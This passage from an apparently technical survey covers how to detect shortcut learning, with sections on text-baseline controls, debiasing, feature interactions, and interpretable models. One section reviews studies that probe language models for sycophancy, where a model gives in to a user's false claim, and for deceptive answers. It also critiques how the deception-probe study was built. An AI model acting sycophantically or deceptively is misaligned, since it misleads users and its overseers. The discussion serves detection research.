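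Nakkiran and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model in which one shared feature agrees with the label except in a fraction $p$ of cases, and each example also has a feature unique to it. If the initial weights are not too extreme, training reaches 100% accuracy on the training examples while accuracy on new ones approaches $1-p$. They present this as good news because memorising the exceptions does not damage the simple rule. But if the simple rule is a shortcut, a model with perfect training accuracy can still rely on it.

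These proofs concern linear models, and it is less certain whether the margin also explains the behavior of large networks. Verma's 2026 results on fake news are at least consistent with that explanation, since DistilBERT's performance dropped more than the linear model's when the topics changed.

### Text baselines as controls for probes

Researchers also study what networks represent internally by training a probe, a small classifier on the network's activations, to predict a property such as whether an answer is deceptive. A high score can mean that the network represents this property, or that the activations encode the words of the text and those words predict the label. A classifier trained on the text alone serves as a control because it measures how well the words predict the label.

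*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies two language models. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user objects with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong." The model under study then either gives in or keeps its position. The researchers trained linear probes to tell these two responses apart. As a control, they trained a logistic regression on weighted word counts from the text.

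| Model | Kind of sycophancy | AUC of the probe | AUC of word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

For Gemma, word counts predict the labels almost as well as the probe does. This is unsurprising, since a response that begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" is easy to recognise. Another language model also assigned the labels by reading the conversations, so the text should contain nearly everything needed to predict them. Llama's probe has a larger lead over word counts, especially for opinions, and Baez and colleagues infer that Llama's activations contain some information beyond the surface of the text. But the comparison shows only that the activations contain more information than word counts do, and a classifier that took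 word order into account might close the gap.

The control also affects how to interpret the study's main finding, that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and Llama does not. A probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on opinions in Gemma but only 0.61 in Llama. Gemma may have a common representation, or it may use similar phrases when it gives in on either kind of question. The word-count scores in the table come from training and testing on the same kind of sycophancy, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is right. Training the word-count model on one kind and testing it on the other would help.

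A network may use what a probe found even when a text baseline performs well. Baez and colleagues also added a vector, calculated from the average difference between sycophantic and other responses, to Gemma's activations. Varying the vector's strength changed the rate of factual sycophancy by up to 68 percentage points. The same procedure changed Llama's rate by only 22 points, although Llama's probe had the larger lead over word counts. An auditor therefore has to change the activations to find out whether they influence behaviour, however well the probe and the control perform.

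#### Misleading wording

If a probe and a text baseline score almost the same, items with misleading wording can distinguish them. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or comparison, and whether it would change something in the world, such as a booking. A prediction counts as correct only if all three are right, so random guessing would succeed one time in eight.

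On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four language models scored 92.5% to 94.8%, and three text baselines scored 83.3% to 86.0%. The researchers then tested 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the model must look up live data, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3% and the baselines scored 35.9% to 38.6%.

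The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 points to at least 20, which is good evidence that the activations hold information that the baselines could not extract from the text. But the probes' scores fell by 30 to 34 points, so the probes evidently depend on surface wording too. The Llama probe remained accurate mainly on whether a request changes something in the world, scoring 97% on the items designed to mislead on that point. It scored 73% on whether a request needs outside information and 67% on whether it needs a calculation.

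Choo and colleagues also gave the models four examples and asked them to classify the ordinary requests in words. The models got all three properties right only 54% to 69% of the time. Part of the difference from the probes reflects the number of examples, since the probes had 1,600 for training. Choo and colleagues note that they did not test whether the models use the information when choosing a tool.

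#### A baseline without the right text

A text baseline can also be too weak to act as a control. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 to distinguish honest from deceptive answers. The probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 for every size. The difference in AUC between the probe and a word-count baseline rose from 0.442 for the smallest model to 0.522 for the largest. Kumar takes this as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways less visible in the text.

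For the two largest models, however, the baseline scored 0.49 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and Kumar notes that this automatically inflates the advantage. With 400 test examples, both scores are well within the range of chance, so it makes more sense to set the baseline to 0.5. The advantage for the largest model then falls from 0.52 to 0.50. This small correction removes part of the apparent growth with size.

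The choice of text for the baseline matters far more. The dataset has 1,000 factual questions, each with one system prompt that asks for an honest answer and another that asks for a false one. The label is which prompt the model received. The activations can reflect this prompt, but the baseline's text evidently excluded it, because the prompt would have revealed the label.

Kumar has direct evidence that the probe detects the prompt. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive, the model answered correctly despite the instruction to lie, so it may not have deceived anyone. If the probe detected false answers, it should do worse on these examples, but for the largest model its AUC was 0.998 on them and 1.000 on the successful lies. Kumar allows that the probe might detect an intention to deceive, but a simpler explanation is that it recognises which instructions the model received.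 A fair text baseline therefore has to include everything the network had read when the researchers recorded its activations.

### Training on what the baseline leaves unexplained

If the tests show that a network relies on a shortcut, the baseline can also help correct the problem. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer trained a main network together with a model of the bias, a method known as a product of experts. For SNLI, the bias model would be a hypothesis-only classifier, trained first and then held fixed.

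Let $b(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the bias model gives to label $y$, and $m(y \mid x)$ the main network's. During training, the method multiplies the two and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{b(y \mid x)\, m(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} b(y' \mid x)\, m(y' \mid x)}.$$

Training adjusts the main network so that the product of its probabilities and the bias model's probabilities fits the labels. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding scores in a maximum-entropy model. Because the bias model's scores are fixed, the network has to learn what must be added to them to fit the labels. At test time, the network makes predictions without the bias model.

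Training with a bias model makes the network learn most from the examples on which the shortcut fails. Suppose the network is at the start of training and gives three labels equal probabilities. Without a bias model, the push on the correct label's score is 1 minus that label's probability, or 0.67, for every example. Now suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. If the correct label is contradiction, the push falls to 0.10, so the network learns little from this example. If the correct label is entailment, the push rises to 0.95.

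How well the correction works depends on the bias model. The main network can still learn any cue that the bias model misses. If the bias model includes legitimate evidence, such as the tendency of specific words to entail general ones like "animal", the correction also makes the main network less likely to learn that evidence.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) gives each SNLI example a weight that decreases with the hypothesis-only model's confidence, whether or not that model is right. Despite the title, the method does not multiply predictions. An example with "nobody" and the label entailment would therefore count for less, although a product of experts learns most from examples of this kind.

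With this weighting, accuracy on SNLI changed from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the network's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.0%. If the two models' errors were independent, their expected agreement would depend on the accuracy of the hypothesis-only model, which Mathew gives as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others. If 45.8% is right, the expected agreement is about 44%, and the weighting would have cut the excess agreement from about 6 points to 1. If 57.7% is right, the expected agreement is about 54%, and the network was already below that before the correction.

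Both figures are also well below the 67.0% that fastText reached on the same task, so Mathew's bias model missed many of the known cues. The best sign of an improvement is that accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six items, on 150 test items with a negation and a high overlap between the two sentences.

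## When cues matter only in combination

The linear models discussed so far add up the contributions of their cues, so each cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every example. In some data, the effect of one cue depends on whether another is present, which statisticians call an interaction. An additive model can completely miss a shortcut that depends on an interaction, even when both cues are on the auditor's list.

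### A combination that never occurs

Manning illustrates the problem with three observations. One has properties A and B, one has only A, and one has only B. The model describes how often each combination occurs and doesn't predict a label. Its only features are "has A" and "has B", each of which averages 2/3 in the data. The maximum-entropy solution therefore treats the properties as independent and multiplies their frequencies to estimate how often they occur together.

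| Combination | Data | Model with A and B | Model with A, B and "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Only A | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Only B | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |

The first model reproduces both averages exactly, but it gives a probability of 1/9 to "neither", a combination that never occurs. Adding a feature for "both" corrects this. Manning notes that the single feature "A or B" would also have worked on its own. Its average is 1, so the model must give "neither" a probability of 0, and it divides the probability evenly among the other three combinations.

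A classifier's task is simpler than this model's, since it only has to predict a label from the two properties. Logistic regression can learn the rule "positive if both cues are present" without a joint feature. With weights of 10 for each cue and an intercept of −15, the score is 5 when both are present and negative otherwise. Changing the intercept to −5 gives the rule "positive if either is present".

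An additive model's probabilities can be wrong even when it classifies well. Suppose there are 100 examples of each combination of two cues, and the label is positive for 90 of the examples with both cues and for 10 in each of the other three groups. The best additive fit gives probabilities of about 81% for both cues, 19% for either one alone and 1% for neither. It classifies as many examples correctly as any rule could. But someone reading its weights would conclude that one cue alone multiplies the odds of a positive label by about 19, when in the data one cue alone has no effect.

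### Exclusive-or

The additive model does worst on the exclusive-or rule, where the label is positive when exactly one of the two cues is present and negative otherwise. With 100 examples of each combination again and no exceptions to the rule, half of the 200 examples with cue 1 are positive, as are half of the 200 without it. The pointwise mutual information and $z$ of cue 1 are therefore both zero, and so are those of cue 2.

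Fitting the cues together does not help. With all weights at zero, the model predicts 100 positives among the 200 examples with cue 1, matching the observed number, and the same holds for cue 2. All the constraints are met, so this is the maximum-entropy solution, and its accuracy is 50%. The rule "positive if either is present" would score 75%, but maximum likelihood does not select it, because the log-likelihood lost on the 100 examples with both cues outweighs the gain on the rest.

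Adding the product of the two cues as a third feature solves the problem. Let the model give log-odds of $c$ to the positive examples and $-c$ to the negative ones, where a penalty keeps $c$ finite. The weights then depend on how the auditor codes the cues:

| Term | Absent = 0, present = 1 | Absent = −1, present = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | $-c$ | 0 |
| Cue 1 | $2c$ | 0 |
| Cue 2 | $2c$ | 0 |
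| Product | $-4c$ | $-c$ |

Both columns give identical predictions. With 0/1 coding, the weight of cue 1 is $2c$, its effect when cue 2 is absent. When cue 2 is present, the product term changes this effect to $-2c$. With −1/+1 coding, the weight is the average of the two effects, which is zero. An auditor who looked only at the $2c$ would report cue 1 as strong evidence for the positive label, so a cue's weight cannot be interpreted without the weights of its interactions.

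The coding also changes the penalty, and therefore which model the software chooses. Excluding the intercept, the L1 penalty on these weights is proportional to $8c$ with 0/1 coding and to $c$ with −1/+1 coding. The L2 penalty is proportional to $24c^2$ and $c^2$, respectively. Indicator (0/1) features suit rare words, but they lead to a larger penalty on a pure interaction.

Such perfect balance is unlikely in real data. If cue 2 occurs in only 10% of texts, independently of cue 1, then 90% of the texts with cue 1 are positive, and any screening test will flag cue 1. In another collection, where cue 2 occurs in 90% of texts, only 10% of the texts with cue 1 are positive. Real interactions therefore tend to affect the scores of single cues, but the direction of the effect can reverse when the data change.

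Schwartz and Stanovsky use an exclusive-or example to object to the competency problems of Gardner and colleagues. The example has four phrases, including "very good" and "not bad", in which only the pairs of words predict the label.

### Shortcuts that compare two sentences

Word overlap is an interaction of practical importance. Knowing that "judge" occurs in the premise, or that it occurs in the hypothesis, reveals little about the label, but knowing that it occurs in both is useful. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, define the lexical overlap heuristic as the assumption that a premise entails every hypothesis built from its words. The heuristic correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

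They also study two narrower versions. The subsequence heuristic assumes that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" seems to imply "The actor danced". The constituent heuristic applies only to complete grammatical units, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran". All three work well on the MNLI training set:

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs | Correct |
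|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The overlap counts include the pairs in the two lower rows. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could handle these by learning to predict a contradiction whenever this pattern appears and keeping the overlap heuristic for everything else. This rule would be a second shortcut, based on an interaction.

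The 2,419 pairs with complete overlap make up 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, so a feature for complete overlap would barely change the accuracy of a named-cue baseline. An auditor who ranked cues by their contribution to accuracy would probably dismiss it.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks rely on the heuristics with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The heuristics give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. Four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, almost always predicted entailment. On the pairs where the heuristics fail, the networks' accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 39% on pairs such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

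People also find the sentences fairly hard, but they make different mistakes. Crowd workers correctly labelled 75% of the entailments and 77% of the other pairs, so they showed no sign of favouring entailment.

Much of the problem seems to come from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, increasing its size by about 8%, the networks generally did very well on HANS. The exception was the Decomposable Attention Model, which ignores word order and so cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". Its accuracy on MNLI also fell, from 72.4% to 66.0%.

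The added data could also create new shortcuts. In one experiment, it included passive premises that do not entail the hypothesis but left out those that do. BERT then scored 0% on the omitted kind, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

Stronger pretraining reduces the reliance on overlap. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored about 52% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that overlap still affects the internal representations of more recent models. They took a sentence, a paraphrase, and a third sentence with many of the original's words but a different meaning, and checked whether the original and the paraphrase had the most similar activations.

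Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed this test, especially in their middle layers. Models trained specifically to represent meaning were almost perfect when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or the roles of subject and object. These results concern similarity between representations, so they don't show that the models would answer a question about the sentences incorrectly.

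### When a partial-input baseline fails

A shortcut that depends on both sentences can be invisible in either one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case by adding a code word to each sentence of the SNLI pairs. The premise gets A, C or E and the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
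|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with each label across the nine combinations, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label by itself. A network that reads both can label every pair correctly without understanding English. This is exclusive-or with three labels. When the nine combinations are equally common, a logistic regression with a feature for each of the six code words gets zero weights and an accuracy of one third. An auditor could therefore run both partial-input baselines and an additive model on the complete input, find no shortcut, and approve a dataset that a nine-entry lookup table can solve.

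Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.10% on the hypotheses alone and 88.28% on complete pairs. When they gave it the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%. This gain of 4.5 points is 15% of the hypothesis-only classifier's error rate.

For example, a model given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera" correctly predicted contradiction. In the training data, children in captions that end in "camera" tend to be smiling. The noun alone could hardly have helped, because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label for every caption, so almost all of the gain must come from combining the noun with the hypothesis.

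Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person, but that is debatable for some items. In their other example, the premise describes a toy train and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys". A person given only "train" and the hypothesis might well guess entailment. Some of the 4.5 points therefore reflect reasonable inference. However, Feng and colleagues tested only one word per premise, and other words may form further shortcuts with the hypothesis.

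Datasets built with these baselines have the same weakness. For SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, the designers selected answers that fooled a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. BERT, which received the full input, still solved the benchmark easily. Feng and colleagues infer that this selection may produce a dataset that is only just too hard for the classifiers used to build it.

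### Too many combinations to list

The obvious remedy is to add the combinations as features, but their number grows quickly. The SNLI vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs and 3.7 trillion triples. Manning explains that statisticians often search all interactions step by step, which is practical with four to eight features. Maximum-entropy language models have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers usually add interactions by hand, guided by knowledge of language.

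Most pairs are also too rare to test. If two unrelated words each occur in 1% of texts, they occur together in about ten texts out of 100,000. With three balanced labels and a Bonferroni correction for 392 million pairs, even a pair that always had the same label would need 23 occurrences to be significant, compared with 14 for a single word.

Someone who suspects a particular relation can define a single feature for it. For example, the feature "every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise" replaces a separate conjunction for each word in the vocabulary, and an additive model can use it like any other cue.

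This also helps when the cue is any one of a group of phrases. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted one of 15 phrases, such as "honestly" and "frankly speaking", into texts labelled with an emotion, more often for some emotions than for others. BERT's accuracy was 91.0% on test texts with the same pattern and 50.2% when they reversed it. An additive model can represent this cue with 15 weights, but each phrase gets only a fifteenth of the occurrences, so its $z$ is about a quarter of the whole group's.

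In another version, the sentence "I wrote this review in" ended with a country for some emotions and a city for others. The test texts used places that had not appeared in training, but BERT still picked up the pattern, and its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 33.7% when Zhou and colleagues reversed it. Weights for individual place names would have been useless to an auditor, who would have needed a feature for countries in general.

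Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to propose such features, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The programs can compare two sentences, count list items or check for any word in a group. On MNLI, the ten features that passed their statistical tests included three versions of word overlap. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, their features referred to six of eight demographic groups, while the top ten single words by pointwise mutual information were all insults.

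They used both sets of features to correct a classifier and compared its accuracy on the group where it did worst. With one correction method, their features gave 71.8%, against 68.2% for the best set of single words. With a product of experts, single words did better, with 69.3% against 66.0%. Their method also cannot find shortcuts that are hard to write as an exact test, such as a topic or style.

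#### Letting an algorithm build the features

An older approach, from Della Pietra, Della Pietra and Lafferty (1995), in *Inducing Features of Random Fields*, builds combinations gradually. The algorithm starts with simple features and repeats three steps:

1. List the candidates, which are the simple features and every conjunction of a simple feature with one already in the model.
2. Estimate each candidate's gain in average log-likelihood while all other weights stay fixed.
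3. Add the candidate with the largest gain and refit all the weights.

For an indicator feature with average $\tilde p$ in the data and $q$ under the current model, the best weight and the gain have simple formulas:

$$\alpha = \log\frac{\tilde p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-\tilde p)}, \qquad \text{gain} = \tilde p \log\frac{\tilde p}{q} + (1-\tilde p)\log\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-q}.$$

Della Pietra and colleagues applied this algorithm to English spelling, without having to list the patterns in advance. It first added a feature for lower-case letters, with a weight of 1.944, and then one for two lower-case letters in a row. The first 1,000 features included one for the ending "ing" and one, with a strong negative weight, for a capital directly after a lower-case letter.

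Keeping the other weights fixed makes it possible to evaluate thousands of candidates, but the estimated gain can be far off. In Manning's table, the feature "both" has an average of 1/3 in the data and 4/9 under the model with A and B. Its estimated gain is 0.026. Refitting all the weights gives an actual improvement of 0.174, almost seven times as large, because the weights of A and B have to change as well. The gain here understates the effect of an interaction, whereas Berger and Printz found that gains overstate the joint effect of overlapping features.

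The algorithm can also miss an interaction entirely. In the exclusive-or example, neither cue has any gain, alone or paired with the label, so the algorithm adds neither, and the full combination never becomes a candidate. It might still find the combination if one cue enters the model because of a chance imbalance or a link with another feature.

### Pairwise terms and trees

When the features are few, a model can consider pairs directly. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that age, for example, need not raise a risk at a constant rate. Adding a term for some pairs of features gives

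$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Caruana and colleagues fitted this type of model to data from pneumonia patients when they rediscovered the effect of asthma. Their 46 features form 1,035 pairs, which a computer can check one by one. But each pair included in the model gives people another two-dimensional chart to read, so such models usually contain only a few interactions, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes.

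A model that fits a curve to each cue does no better on exclusive-or than one that fits a weight to each cue. Adding pairwise terms lets it solve exclusive-or, but it still fails on a similar rule for three cues, in which the label is positive if an odd number are present. If all eight combinations of cues are equally common, no single cue or pair of cues gives any information about the label.

Decision trees can represent longer combinations. A tree splits the examples by one feature, then splits each group by another, so a tree with three levels can represent an interaction of three cues. On exclusive-or, the first split brings no improvement, so an algorithm finds the rule only if it continues to the second split. Ensembles of hundreds of trees are usually more accurate than a single tree, but they don't provide a short list of rules to read. For instance, only importance scores were available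 to explain the random forest for VSI-Bench.

An auditor can still use an ensemble to measure how much interactions matter. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared several kinds of model on ten datasets with between 6 and 57 features. The table gives the AUC averaged over all ten, and for predicting deaths in intensive care from a dataset called MIMIC-II:

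| Model | Interactions | Ten datasets | MIMIC-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| Additive model with curves built from trees | none | 0.866 | 0.834 |
| Boosted trees with three levels | up to three features | 0.866 | 0.847 |
| Random forest | many features | 0.855 | 0.860 |

On average, the boosted trees did no better than the additive curves, so interactions contributed little to these predictions, though they evidently did contribute on the intensive-care data. These datasets are all tables of measurements, and the result may not carry over to text, where relations between words matter more. An interaction could also barely change the AUC because it affects few examples, as word overlap does in MNLI.

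### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even without interactions, additive models can explain the same data in conflicting ways. Chang and colleagues show this with two versions of the tree-based additive model, both trained to predict reoffending from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. One version builds its curves by going through the features in turn, while the other always improves the curve that reduces the error most. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745, a difference far smaller than the variation between training runs.

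The first model showed a clear effect of race on the predicted risk, and the second showed almost none. The second model relies mostly on a few strong features, which can absorb the effect of race if they correlate with race. The L1 penalty does something similar when it keeps one of two nearly identical cues and drops the other. Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to tell which model is closer to the causal truth, but they recommend the first for finding possible bias because it gives people something to investigate.

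The sparse version also did worse for some small groups. Its loss (a measure of how wrong its probabilities are) was 0.5% higher overall but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, though the second figure is uncertain because there were only 31 of them. It was also less accurate for small racial groups in a much larger dataset on incomes, although there it was worse for everyone.

Fitting smooth curves can also hide a shortcut. In the intensive-care data, one feature measures how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Doctors often skip this test for healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. Two of the methods, including the tree-based one, showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The drop exposes a shortcut because that value indicates that nobody ordered the test. A method that fits smooth curves could not represent the drop, and it underestimated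 the risk for patients with nearby values.

Sharp changes in a curve can also come from the method used to fit it. The tree-based curve for blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those thresholds. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes for the same patients from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still found a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Treatment may still explain the original dips, but they are weaker evidence for that explanation than they appear.

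### Separating a cue's own effect from its interactions

Pairwise terms make the explanation even less certain, because a model can move part of an effect from a single feature to a pair without changing any prediction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this for "and" and "or". Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a cue is present and 0 if not, and let $s$ be +1 when exactly one is present and −1 otherwise. Then

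$$\begin{aligned}
x_1 \text{ and } x_2 &= \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big) - \tfrac14 s,\\
x_1 \text{ or } x_2 &= \tfrac34 + \tfrac12\big(x_1-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12\big(x_2-\tfrac12\big) + \tfrac14 s.
\end{aligned}$$

Apart from the constant, the formulas for "and" and "or" differ only in the sign of an exclusive-or term. They describe the output itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. On another scale the interaction can change or disappear, just as taking logarithms turns the product of two positive numbers into a sum. This is why logistic regression could separate "and" and "or" without a joint feature.

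To make the division unique, Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as the part of the output's variation that no smaller set of features can explain. Every row and column in the table for a pair of features must then average zero. Their algorithm subtracts each row's average from the table and adds it to the effect of the corresponding single feature, does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero.

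We can apply it to the exclusive-or model with 0/1 coding, where each cue had a weight of $2c$, the product had $-4c$ and the intercept was $-c$. The table shows the interaction term for each combination, with all four equally common:

| Combination | Start | After averaging over cue 2 | After averaging over cue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $-4c$ | $-2c$ | $-c$ |
| Only cue 1 | 0 | $2c$ | $c$ |
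| Only cue 2 | 0 | 0 | $c$ |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | $-c$ |

When cue 1 is present, the interaction initially averages $-2c$. Moving this average to cue 1 cancels its weight of $2c$. The next step leaves cue 2 with an effect of $c$ whether it is present or absent. Adding this constant to the intercept makes the intercept zero, so only the interaction remains, as in the model with −1/+1 coding.

The procedure works for any model made of tables, including boosted trees with two levels. In a model of California house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this oddity, and the chart then showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. In a model trained to imitate the COMPAS risk score, many single-feature effects initially had the opposite sign from those in other additive models. Purification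 brought the models' effects much closer together.

The division is unique only for a given distribution of the features, because the averages depend on how common each combination is. In the exclusive-or model, the effect of cue 1 is $1.6c$ if cue 2 occurs in 10% of texts, independently of cue 1, but $-1.6c$ if cue 2 occurs in 90%, although the model and its predictions are the same. Lengerich and colleagues recommend using the true distribution but acknowledge that it is seldom known, and in their COMPAS analysis the choice of distribution noticeably changed the strength of the effects. To predict a cue's effect in deployment, an auditor therefore needs to estimate how often it will occur there together with the cues it interacts with.

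## When nobody has named the features

Pairwise terms and purification help only if the auditor can already name the cues. The features in text and patient records usually have names, but a model receives an image as pixels, a recording as air-pressure readings, and the inside of a neural network as a list of activations. A linear model of these inputs is still a weighted sum, but a person can't interpret a weight of 0.4 on activation 1,207 without knowing what raises that activation.

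Researchers can name such features in several ways. In each case, an auditor needs to know who supplied the name and what result would show it is wrong.

### Small patches of an image

If the parts of an image are small enough, a person can look at each one and say what it shows. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets, which score small squares of an image separately. For each patch $p$, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, $\phi(p)$. The score for category $k$ is an average over all $N$ patches:

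$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} w_k \cdot \phi(p).$$

The computation of $\phi(p)$ is as hard to interpret as that of any deep network, but the model adds the patch scores together, so the auditor knows exactly how much each patch contributed.

Brendel and Bethge tested BagNets on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct category was among the model's top five guesses for 87.6% of the photographs. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, an early deep network that received the whole image. These scores measure how well unnamed local cues predict the label, much as a named-cue baseline does for named cues.

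A person names the features by looking at the patches with the highest scores. For the tench, a large fish, many of these patches show fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up in the photographs. Brendel and Bethge also collected high-scoring patches from photographs of other categories, and these help to correct a name. The patches for "book jacket" contain text from covers, but text on T-shirts and websites also scores highly, so "printed text" is a better name for this cue than "book cover".

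Looking at patches doesn't always reveal which feature the model relies on. A patch with fingers on green also contains skin colour and a blurred background, and any of these could be responsible for the score. The model also can't represent some cues. A BagNet ignores where each patch lies, so it couldn't have used the corner positions that gave away the label in the star and moon pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. For the same reason, it would give five loose wheels a higher bicycle score than a photograph of a real bicycle.

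The names help audit an ordinary network only if that network depends on the same patches. To test this, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small patches that a BagNet scored highest and measured the probability that other networks gave to their leading category. In VGG-16, the average probability fell to between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on the BagNet. The best of four methods that had direct access to VGG-16 lowered it to 0.16. In the deeper ResNet-50, masking the BagNets' patches lowered it to between 0.26 and 0.29, and the best other method lowered it to 0.38.

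They also masked patches one at a time and then together. In an additive model, the evidence lost by masking each patch alone adds up to the evidence lost by masking them all. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions between patches, so a list of patches explains those networks less completely.

### A sparse final layer

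In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features that a network's earlier layers compute and refitted its final linear layer with an elastic net, a penalty that combines L1 and L2. From a series of fits with different penalties, they chose the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

For ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per category were enough, compared with 2,048 in the original layer. The table shows accuracy with all the features, with only the features with the largest weights (ten per category for ImageNet, five for sentiment), and with only the rest.

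| Task | Final layer | All features | Largest weights only | Remaining features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Sentiment | original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment | sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

Someone who examined the five largest weights in the original sentiment model would have studied features that barely beat chance by themselves, whereas the five largest weights in the sparse model account for all of its accuracy.

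The features still need names. For text, Wong and colleagues used LIME to estimate how strongly each word raises or lowers a feature, averaged the estimates over many sentences, and displayed the top words as a word cloud. For images, they generated a picture that activates the feature as strongly as possible.

To test whether people can use such pictures, they showed crowd workers five features of an unnamed category, with their weights, and three photographs. The workers had to pick the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that category. They succeeded 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one, while guessing would give 33.3%. The network had been trained to resist small adversarial changes to its inputs, which makes the generated pictures easier to recognise, so the success rate with the sparse layer may be lower for ordinary networks.

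#### Did people find biases this way?

Earlier researchers had found that Toxic-BERT, a classifier for abusive comments, treats mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, but they needed comments labelled by group to discover this. In the sparse version, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for toxic features, so the bias was visible without group labels. In the original layer, the share was only 7.5% for the ten features with the largest weights.

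A second model, Debiased-BERT, was supposed to have overcome the problem. Its sparse version no longer used identity words as evidence of toxicity, but these words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that indicate a harmless comment. To test whether the model treated identity words as evidence of harmlessness, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had classified correctly. The prediction changed to harmless in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and in 62.2% with the original layer, so the original model also had the weakness found through the sparse layer.

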